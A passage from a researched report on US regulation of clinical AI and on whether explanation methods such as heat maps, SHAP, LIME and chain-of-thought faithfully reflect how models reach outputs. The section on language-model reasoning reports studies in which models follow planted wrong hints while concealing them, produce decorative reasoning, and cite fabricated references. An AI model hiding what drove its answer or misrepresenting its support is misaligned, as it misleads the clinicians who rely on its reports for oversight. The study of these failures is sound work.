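| 3. Support for a professional | Fails, as it gives a specific finding | Fails, as it gives a specific warning | Fails if it names one drug, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
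| 4. Basis open to review | Cannot rescue it | Fails, as there is too little time | Passes if the decision is not urgent and the basis is clear |
| Result | Regulated device | Regulated device | Possibly free from device requirements |

The X-ray program fails the criteria because it analyses an image. It would still fail if it added a heat map or replaced the neural network with an interpretable model. The FDA even classes software as a device if it offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on an image. A clinician can verify a mark on an X-ray fairly easily, so the criteria do not sort software by how easily a clinician can check it.

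The first issue for the sepsis score is how often it receives readings. The FDA says that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a "pattern", but that hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do. A score connected to a bedside monitor would therefore fail the first criterion, though it might pass if it used only a nurse's occasional measurements.

In either case, the alert makes the program a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. The FDA already held this position in 2022. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) notes that the news site STAT made it a headline that year.

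The FDA's example makes no exception for simple methods, so the points table for sepsis would also be a device if it set off an alarm. A nurse can add up the points in seconds, but reviewing the basis for the alarm also means judging whether the points suit the patient, which takes longer.

The antibiotic program has the best chance of avoiding regulation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes an FDA example in which software recommends one approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA still considers naming a single drug a failure to meet the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate,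 and it could withdraw this policy. A program that listed several suitable antibiotics could meet the third criterion outright.

The program might recommend a broader antibiotic because the patient was in hospital last month and could carry resistant bacteria. Under the fourth criterion, the doctor should be able to see that the hospital stay affected the recommendation, which guideline makes it relevant, and whether the list of earlier antibiotics is incomplete. If the developer intended the program for patients with suspected sepsis who need treatment within the hour, it would fail this criterion because the decision would be urgent.

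### Regulated devices and IDx-DR

The FDA evaluates regulated software for safety and effectiveness, and its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documents it recommends that manufacturers submit for this evaluation. Manufacturers bring many moderate-risk devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Manufacturers must provide directions for use, but no general rule requires them to explain each output. The X-ray program could be sold without a heat map if the evidence of its performance satisfied the FDA.

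US device law has no general counterpart to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires manufacturers to make human oversight possible. Whether a clinician has to confirm a device's output depends on the use the FDA has authorised.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. The program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Staff at a primary care office take the photographs. If the photographs are clear enough, the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in twelve months.

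The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The FDA accepted this performance as sufficient, even though no clinician would check the program's reading and the result would come with no explanation of how the program reached it.

People still oversee IDx-DR in some ways. A practice chooses whether to use it, and a specialist examines the patients it refers, which should reveal most false alarms. But about one in eight patients with the disease would receive a negative result, and nobody would routinely recheck their photographs before the next screening. An explanation might not help these patients much, because a list of the damage the program found would omit any damage it missed.

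IDx-DR does not explain its results, and clinicians do not review them case by case. It is evidence that a regulator will accept testing in place of both explanation and review, but not that either can replace the other.

The FDA is considering a similar approach to generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It does not appear to want a separate standard of evidence for these devices. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards.

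Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. By that reasoning, the user's ability to verify an output is a safeguard. These are ideas for discussion, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not change policy. The agency took comments until 19 October 2026.

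### State rules that require a person

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to help decide whether care is medically necessary. AI may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

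The bill does not require the insurer to explain how its AI reached a recommendation. If a program recommends refusing a patient ten more days in a rehabilitation hospital, the physician can read the file, decide that the patient still needs the care and approve it without knowing why the program recommended refusal. Other California rules require health plans to give clinical reasons when they refuse care, but those reasons explain the decision rather than the program's output.

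The physician in this example can verify the recommendation from the file, so the bill's approach is reasonable. The approach is less reliable if she has a hundred files to review in a morning and tends to agree with the program. The bill sets no minimum time for a review. An explanation might show her which files need a closer look, but it might also give her a convenient reason to agree.

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing starts with strict human review and then relaxes it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes a program from the company Nolla Health that can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The physician's role changes in three stages:

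| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

On Liu and Liu's scale of clinical autonomy, the program moves from A2, where a person authorises each action, to A3 after the hundredth patient. The state's later draft law would not count the review in the program's second and third stages as "meaningful review", because the draft excludes spot checks and checks made after the output has reached the patient.

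These stages depend on the number of patients, not on whether anyone can explain the program's choices. The early reviews partly test the program, and good results give the state a reason to allow more autonomy. But 500 patients is a small sample for detecting rare harms. If the program made a dangerous mistake in one patient in a thousand, there would be about a 60% chance that it made none in the first 500. The short list of skin treatments limits the possible damage and probably justifies the lighter review better than the patient count does.

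### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) completed another federal rule, HTI-1, which set transparency requirements for software in electronic health records. The rule was meant to help clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, and certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

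From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data and tested performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule covered sepsis alerts, but the attributes did not explain individual scores.

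ONC finalised a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still eliminates the source attributes, which ONC calls AI "model cards".

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) generally takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October. A few amendments follow on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the decision-support change for the general effective date, so the disclosure duties still formally applied in early December.

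When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had shown that the model cards were clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The cards could still be useful to the hospital committee that chooses a sepsis program, though nurses probably rarely read 31 attributes during a shift.

The repeal does not change the FDA's four criteria, so developers that want to stay outside device law still have to give clinicians the basis for a recommendation. For other predictive tools in certified records, hospitals may have to ask for the information the model cards contained or require it by contract.

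## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the model

US guidance on decision support calls on developers to show clinicians the key variables behind a recommendation. For automated decisions, the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the method an organisation actually applied to a person's data. Both assume that someone can find out what determined an output. But a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe how the model produced its output, even when that output is correct for the patient.

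According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, the most common post-hoc methods in medical AI are Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. Grad-CAM colours images, while SHAP and LIME usually give each input a number. Language models can also give reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences.

### Heat maps

The neural network in an X-ray program processes the image in layers. The later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, and each grid has high values wherever the network detected a particular pattern, such as a type of edge or texture. Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which its developers introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), turns these grids into a heat map:

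1. Run the network on the X-ray and take its score for one finding, such as a collapsed lung.
2. For each grid in the last pattern-detecting layer, calculate how much the score would change if the grid's values rose slightly. The average of these changes is the grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, and keep only the positive values, which favour the finding.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

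The map is coarse because the grids are coarse. If a grid has seven squares on each side, each square is about five centimetres wide on an adult's chest film, far wider than the very thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, heat maps are meant to let a physician see whether the model focuses on the areas she would focus on or on irrelevant ones. This works only if the map depends on what the network learned. A map that only traced the outlines of the ribs and heart might look convincing whatever the network had learned.

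Adebayo and colleagues devised a way to check this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a heat map of this kind. They replaced a trained network's numerical settings with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. If the maps stay the same after the network has lost everything it learned, they cannot reflect what it learned. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels and looked for a difference in the maps, a check described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

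*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two explanation methods fully passed tests of whether their maps depend on what the network has learned. Most of the others produced much the same map of a handwritten zero for a network trained on random labels as for a properly trained one. Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Grad-CAM, a variant with sharper and more attractive maps, did not.

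The check is not conclusive, however, whether a method passes or fails. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. A method that had failed the original check passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method can also pass because its maps depend on the network, even if they are a poor guide to the network's decisions.

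### Heat maps on chest X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten common findings. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven located the findings less accurately than radiologists did. Grad-CAM, one of the seven, fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It was more accurate when the model was more confident, so a doctor would get the least accurate maps in the cases where she most needed help.

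This comparison does not directly measure faithfulness, because a map that points away from the disease may either misrepresent the network or correctly show that the network relied on something else. The second case would be a useful warning if doctors could distinguish it from the first.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps give such a warning. They trained a convolutional network, the type Grad-CAM was designed for, and a vision transformer, a newer design, on X-rays from one US hospital. They then ran both on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, depending on the network and site, so there were many errors to detect.

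The heat maps passed the randomisation check. But on 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point fell inside the diseased area in only 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own marks. At the training hospital, the transformer's hottest point never fell on a collapsed lung.

To see whether the maps could warn of wrong flags, the researchers measured how strongly each map's heat was concentrated on the chest rather than on the edges of the image. They then calculated the chance that a correct flag would have a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. At the training hospital, the result was 48% for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer. The same calculation gave 65% and 66% when it used the distance between the network's score and its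 threshold for flagging, a simple measure of confidence that doesn't require a map.

For the convolutional network in Hanoi, map concentration was somewhat informative, scoring 62%, but confidence scored higher, at 69%. At the training hospital, after adjusting for confidence, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany an error. A hospital in Hanoi that therefore treated concentrated maps as a sign of error would have trusted the wrong maps. Adding the maps to a confidence-based warning system from the training hospital never improved it by more than about one percentage point on the same scale.

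These results concern a number calculated from the map, and a radiologist who looks at the map might notice things that the number leaves out. Still, the way many networks calculate their scores is a reason to expect little from Grad-CAM. If a network averages its final grids to calculate its score, the map (before step 3 removes the negative values) is the score spread out over the image, so it contains no independent evidence about whether the score is right.

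### Where the model looked and what it found there

Even a perfectly placed map shows only which part of an image mattered to a model, not what the model found there. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam describe this gap in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). People tend to fill it with their own reasoning.

Suppose the map on a chest X-ray is bright over the upper left lung. That area contains the thin line of the lung's edge, several ribs, and perhaps a fold of skin or a plastic tube that a doctor has inserted to drain air from the chest. The radiologist sees the line and assumes that the program detected it too. But many of the training images labelled "collapsed lung" may have come from patients who already had a tube, and the program may have learned to detect the tube. If so, its maps would look right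 and its results on similar patients would be good, but it would fail on patients who had not yet been treated, who need it most.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criticism to SHAP and LIME. These methods show which inputs affected a prediction but not what association the model learned, so users may imagine human-like reasoning when the model is only using a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* similarly argues that a highlighted segment of a heart tracing does not prove that the algorithm bases its prediction on heart physiology. It adds that moving an electrode slightly can shift the heat map drastically without changing the prediction.

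How much the gap matters depends on how the radiologist uses the map. If she uses it only to decide where to look, and then checks that spot for the lung's edge herself, she can verify the finding even if the program relied on the drain. But an unfaithful map could mislead her if she takes it as evidence that the program is right. So an explanation can sometimes help oversight without being faithful, if the overseer can check the output in some other way.

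### Shapley values

For programs that use readings instead of images, the usual explanation is a list of inputs with a number beside each. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the patient's score and a baseline.

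SHAP takes in the model, one patient's readings and a set of other patients for comparison. For every combination of readings, it estimates the score the model would give if it knew only those readings, filling in the rest from the comparison patients. The credit for reading *i* is then:

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here *n* is the number of readings, *S* is any set of readings without *i*, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the readings in *S*. The last bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average of this change over every possible order of revealing the readings.

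Take a sepsis program with two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For simplicity, the comparison is one typical patient, whose risk is 0.10. With this patient's lactate alone the program gives 0.30, with her heart rate alone 0.20, and with both 0.60. There are only two orders:

- Lactate first adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Lactate second adds 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The average is **0.30**.
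- Heart rate first adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Heart rate second adds 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The average is **0.20**.

The credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes that Shapley values guarantee this equality, unlike methods such as LIME.

The nurse would see "lactate +0.30, heart rate +0.20" and might conclude that each reading raised the risk by that amount on its own. In fact lactate alone raised it by 0.20 and heart rate alone by 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appeared only because both were abnormal, and the formula split it equally between them. A program with no such interaction can produce the same explanation:

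| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart rate only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both readings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Credit for lactate** | **0.30** | **0.30** |
| **Credit for heart rate** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

Suppose both programs sound an alarm when their output is above 0.25, and the patient's lactate returns to the typical value while her heart rate stays high. Program A's output drops to 0.20 and its alarm stops, while Program B's drops only to 0.30 and its alarm continues. The nurse could not have predicted this difference from the explanations, because they were identical.

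The credits also do not show whether either reading causes anything in the patient. High lactate and a fast heart rate are signs of sepsis, not its cause. A drug that slowed the heart would lower the score without treating the infection. SHAP would also credit lactate if the test's presence in the record reflected only a doctor's suspicion.

For larger models, SHAP usually has to approximate, because even thirty readings form more than a billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Vital signs are not independent, so the approximation runs the model on sets of values that patients rarely have, such as dangerously low blood pressure with otherwise perfect readings. The model's scores for these unlikely cases still affect the credit given to each of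 the real patient's readings.

### Local approximations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model around a single prediction, as Lundberg and Lee's *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) puts it. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies that most resemble the patient. The weights in that sum are the explanation. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes the fitted sum as a simple linear model that mimics the original in a small area.

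The size of that area can change the explanation. For example, a program might add 0.20 to the risk score once lactate passes 2 mmol/L, and nothing more at higher levels. The patient's lactate is 4. If LIME only tries values between 3.5 and 4.5, the score never changes and lactate gets a weight of about zero, even though it raised her risk score. If LIME tries values from 1 to 7, lactate gets a clear positive weight. Both weights describe the program accurately over the range tried, but the nurse doesn't know which range LIME used.

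### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A nurse who sees a positive credit for a reading will probably assume that a higher reading would have meant a higher score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published 2024) that this inference is unreliable for a family of methods that includes SHAP.

The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score for the comparison group. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, the credit for an input depends only on that input's contribution. Developers often cite these properties as reasons to trust SHAP.

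A program that scores sepsis risk from body temperature alone shows the problem. Both very low and very high temperatures can accompany sepsis, so the score is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because temperature is the only input, completeness requires its credit to equal the patient's score minus the average score. A patient at 35°C has an above-average score, so her temperature gets positive credit, even though a slightly higher temperature would lower her score. Another patient, at 38°C, might have exactly the average score, so his temperature gets zero credit, even though half a degree more would raise his score sharply.

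Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any model that is flexible enough, which includes most neural networks. For any two ways that a model might behave near a patient, they showed how to construct two models that behave in those ways and receive the same credit. A user who sees only the credit cannot tell them apart. Formally, for any rule that uses the credits to decide how the model behaves:

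specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule is guaranteed to detect a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often it is guaranteed to rule the behaviour out when it is absent. For example, a developer may want to know whether an X-ray program relies on a hospital's watermark. If her rule is guaranteed to detect this reliance 80% of the time, it cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of the programs that ignore the watermark. She could match those rates by guessing at random, answering "relies on the watermark" 80% of the time.

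The researchers also tested SHAP on networks trained on eight standard datasets, since real networks may be better behaved than worst-case models built to defeat it. They asked whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did little better than guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The theorems also leave exceptions. SHAP is safest for linear models, where it is least needed, because its credits correctly identify how those models behave.

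*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that the problem arises even in very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups instead of single inputs. In the sepsis example, the nurse would see that lactate and heart rate together added 0.50, which is less detailed but harder to misread.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A developer can test whether a program uses a watermark or a chest drain by altering that feature on many X-rays and seeing whether the scores change. This takes more computing than a single explanation, and each question needs its own test, but it measures the model's behaviour directly.

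### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation applies the same idea to one patient. Given the model, the patient's readings and a result the user wants to compare, the method searches for a small change to the readings that would produce that result. The Court of Justice thought this kind of account might be enough under the GDPR. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may find such explanations particularly useful because they resemble the way a person would justify a decision.

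It can also distinguish the two sepsis programs. With a typical lactate value, Program A would have given 0.20, below the alarm threshold of 0.25, while Program B would have given 0.30 and still sounded the alarm. These statements are true of both programs because the results came from running them.

A counterfactual shows only some of the many changes that could silence an alarm, and the method has to select which ones. Some changes are impossible, such as making the patient ten years younger, or unlikely, such as normalising one vital sign while the others stay abnormal. A counterfactual also describes what would change the score, which a nurse could mistake for advice on what would help the patient.

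### Reasons written by language models

Large language models generate text one piece at a time. If a doctor asks one for a diagnosis, it can write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps read like a colleague's reasoning. They may influence the answer, since the model generates it after them, but they are not guaranteed to include the factors that determined it.

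In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that models produced false medical content less often when they wrote out their steps. This is a reason to use the technique, but it does not show that the written steps are a record of how the model reached its answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this with models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They found that the reasoning often left out hints that had affected the answer.

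Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line stating that a wrong option was correct:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
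|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

A model that takes instructions might reasonably treat such a hint as authoritative, so following it is not surprising. Concealing the hint's influence is the bigger problem for oversight. In a hospital, the hint could be a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter. If the model adopts it and gives several clinical reasons without mentioning the letter, the doctor may think she has an independent second opinion when the model has only repeated the first. Claude's admissions would help her, although they did not make Claude less likely to follow the hint.

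Researchers disagree about what these omissions prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues in its title against treating the text as an explanation. A paper it cites argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That argument has some merit, because every explanation leaves something out, and the steps the model wrote may still have contributed to its answer. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would want to know about the factor that changed it.

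Another test is to remove the evidence that a step relies on. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each step, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This suggests that many steps were not necessary, but a faithful explanation could produce the same result. If a patient has fever, a stiff neck and bacteria in the spinal fluid, a doctor can honestly cite all three as reasons for diagnosing meningitis and still make the diagnosis if one were missing.

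The researchers also found that removing a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. GPT-5 had the largest gap, but its rate of corrected answers comes from only eight questions.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and changed medical facts in the questions, for example by turning "mild" into "severe", reversing a "no", or changing the patient's age or sex. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form. The model's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and its answer did not change.

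Overall, for 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not an error in itself. The omission of the new fact from the reasoning is stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written steps or asked for an answer without any steps.

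The rate varied from 26% to 96% between models. A low rate is not always a good sign, because the model with 26% got only 24% of its answers right and may have been unstable. Most of the models were small, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial ones, so the 72.9% figure should not be applied to the strongest current models.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out a further weakness in tests that edit a model's chain of thought. A medical model that reads images and text may follow the edited version because it follows whatever text it is given, and a tester could mistake this for evidence that the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

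*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's internal processing with its written reasons. It also warns against inferring faithfulness from the quality of an explanation, because a model can give a complete and correct argument that did not cause its answer.

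### Whether evidence supports the answer

A doctor may not need to know what caused a model's answer if she can check it against a reliable source, even one the model found after reaching the answer. But the source has to support what the model wrote.

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read reports of 97 clinical trials and judge how likely flaws in each trial were to have distorted its results. For each judgment, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages from the report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported the judgment.

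The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the judgments, with GPT-5 highest at 64.3%. Yet GPT-5 and o3-mini matched the human reviewers on every trial when the researchers reduced the overall verdict to two categories, so correct conclusions often lacked supporting passages.

The search may have missed some supporting passages. The rate of support rose substantially when the judge was given five passages instead of one, and might have risen further with more. GPT-5 also judged its own work. The study concerns assessments of trials, not advice about patients.

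In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, researchers tested seven language models on 800 common medical questions and found that the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model. Tools that search the literature before answering seem to have largely solved the cruder problem of invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations from one such tool and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

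A bad reference can be a sign that an answer is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 answered 78.3% of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. In a sample of its answers, 15.9% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones contained fabricated or misrepresented references. If those rates held for all 203 questions, finding a bad reference would raise the chance that an answer was wrong from about 22% to about 47%. This is a stronger signal than the heat maps gave, and a doctor can get it without knowing how the model works internally, although looking up the reference takes time.

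Liang and colleagues suggest automating part of this work by sending only unsupported claims to an expert. In their data, an expert would still receive over a third of the judgments, including many that were correct.

### Interpretable models and their accuracy

No post-hoc explanation can match its model perfectly, so Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that such explanations should be avoided when the stakes are high. A points table for sepsis is faithful by design because the table is the model, and a nurse reading it can also check whether someone entered a wrong value.

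The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin replies that the trade-off is often a myth for data with meaningful variables, such as age or laboratory results, because many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Developers may not find the simple ones because they do not look, or because a company can charge more for a secret formula.

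The two sides disagree less than it appears, because much depends on the data. Rudin's claim is most plausible for the sepsis score, which uses a few dozen readings that each mean something to a nurse, and much less plausible for X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing and the network has to learn its own patterns. Researchers are also trying to build interpretable image models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one that shows how much each patch of an image contributed, and its maps changed when the researchers randomised its settings, as faithful maps should. But the maps do not show what in a patch affected the model's output.

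Interpretable models also have limits unrelated to accuracy. A points table with 200 rows is faithful, but no nurse could follow it during a shift. A clear table can still rely on a bad variable, such as a test that only reflects the doctor's suspicion. The table shows that the test earns points, but a person still has to recognise why that is a mistake.

When a faithfully explained program is less accurate than an opaque one, a hospital has to decide how much accuracy to give up for faithfulness. For example, an opaque program might detect 85 of every 100 sepsis cases and a points table 80, with the same number of false alarms. If explanation matters only because it makes oversight work, the table is the better choice only if reading it helps staff catch at least five more of the missed cases than they would with the opaque program. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations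 help clinicians that much. If patients are owed a true account of how a program rated them, the table has a value that this comparison leaves out.

*Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* bases how intelligible a program must be on whether a physician can check its output. It accepts an opaque network for tasks such as outlining the heart on a scan, because she can see whether the outline is right. It asks for much more intelligibility when a program gives a diagnosis or predicts what will happen to the patient. Some philosophers would accept an opaque program for diagnosis and prediction too if trials had shown it to be reliable.

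## How a clinician checks an AI output

Whether clinicians need an explanation of an AI output depends on how else they can verify it. A physician can see whether a program has outlined the heart correctly, but a nurse cannot check a sepsis score by eye.

### Three ways of checking

A clinician can compare an output with independent evidence, examine the reasons that come with it, or consult the program's track record on similar patients.

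To compare an output with the evidence, a clinician needs access to that evidence, the skill to interpret it, and time. A radiologist, for example, checks an AI's mark on a film by looking for the lung's edge, as she would to check a colleague's mark.

Only one of these checks, examining the reasons, needs an explanation. For example, a nurse might see that a high lactate raised a patient's score, and know that the laboratory has since withdrawn the result because it mixed up two samples. The explanation has to be faithful for this check to work, because if the program had relied on something else, correcting the lactate would not correct the score.

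To judge an output by the program's track record, a clinician needs results from patients like her own, such as how often its alarms were correct. These results provide transparency about the system but don't explain any single output. Many clinicians ask for this kind of information. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians wanted to judge programs by their error rates, false positives and validation studies. The obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* also wanted a program that reads fetal heart tracings to be reliable, and kept the final judgement for themselves.

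However, a clinician who knows only a program's average accuracy has no reason to trust it more for one patient than for another. If it is right more often than she is, her best policy is always to follow it, and then the two together do no better than the program alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that she can do better if she knows which kinds of output tend to be wrong. If the X-ray program rarely marks a healthy lung but often misses small collapses, she can accept its marks quickly and spend her time on the unmarked films.

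A track record also lets a hospital find faults that nobody could see in a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for bleeding on head scans. Radiologists correct individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers check whether the program's performance is declining. The safety officers might discover that false alarms doubled after the hospital bought a new scanner, but they would not catch an error in an individual patient's result.

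### What different outputs allow

Medical outputs differ in what a clinician can compare them with:

| Output | Example | Evidence for comparison | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible finding | A mark on a collapsed lung | The film | Whether the program missed something elsewhere |
| Measurement | The width of a tumour | The scan and a ruler | Small errors |
| Summary | A digest of the patient's chart | The chart | What the summary leaves out |
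| Treatment advice | A choice of antibiotic | Guidelines, studies and the patient | Whether the evidence fits this patient |
| Risk forecast | A sepsis score | Current signs, which settle little | Whether the risk is right |
| Finding no human can see | A weak heart, detected from a normal-looking heart tracing | A different test | The finding itself, until the test is done |

A chart may hold hundreds of notes, so checking a summary of it takes much longer than checking a mark on a film. References to the original notes make it easier to check what the summary says, but they do not help a clinician find what it leaves out. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online discussion about an AI-written discharge summary that listed the drugs a patient had started but not the reasons for an unusual combination. A reader had to notice that the reasons were missing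 and then find them in the source records.

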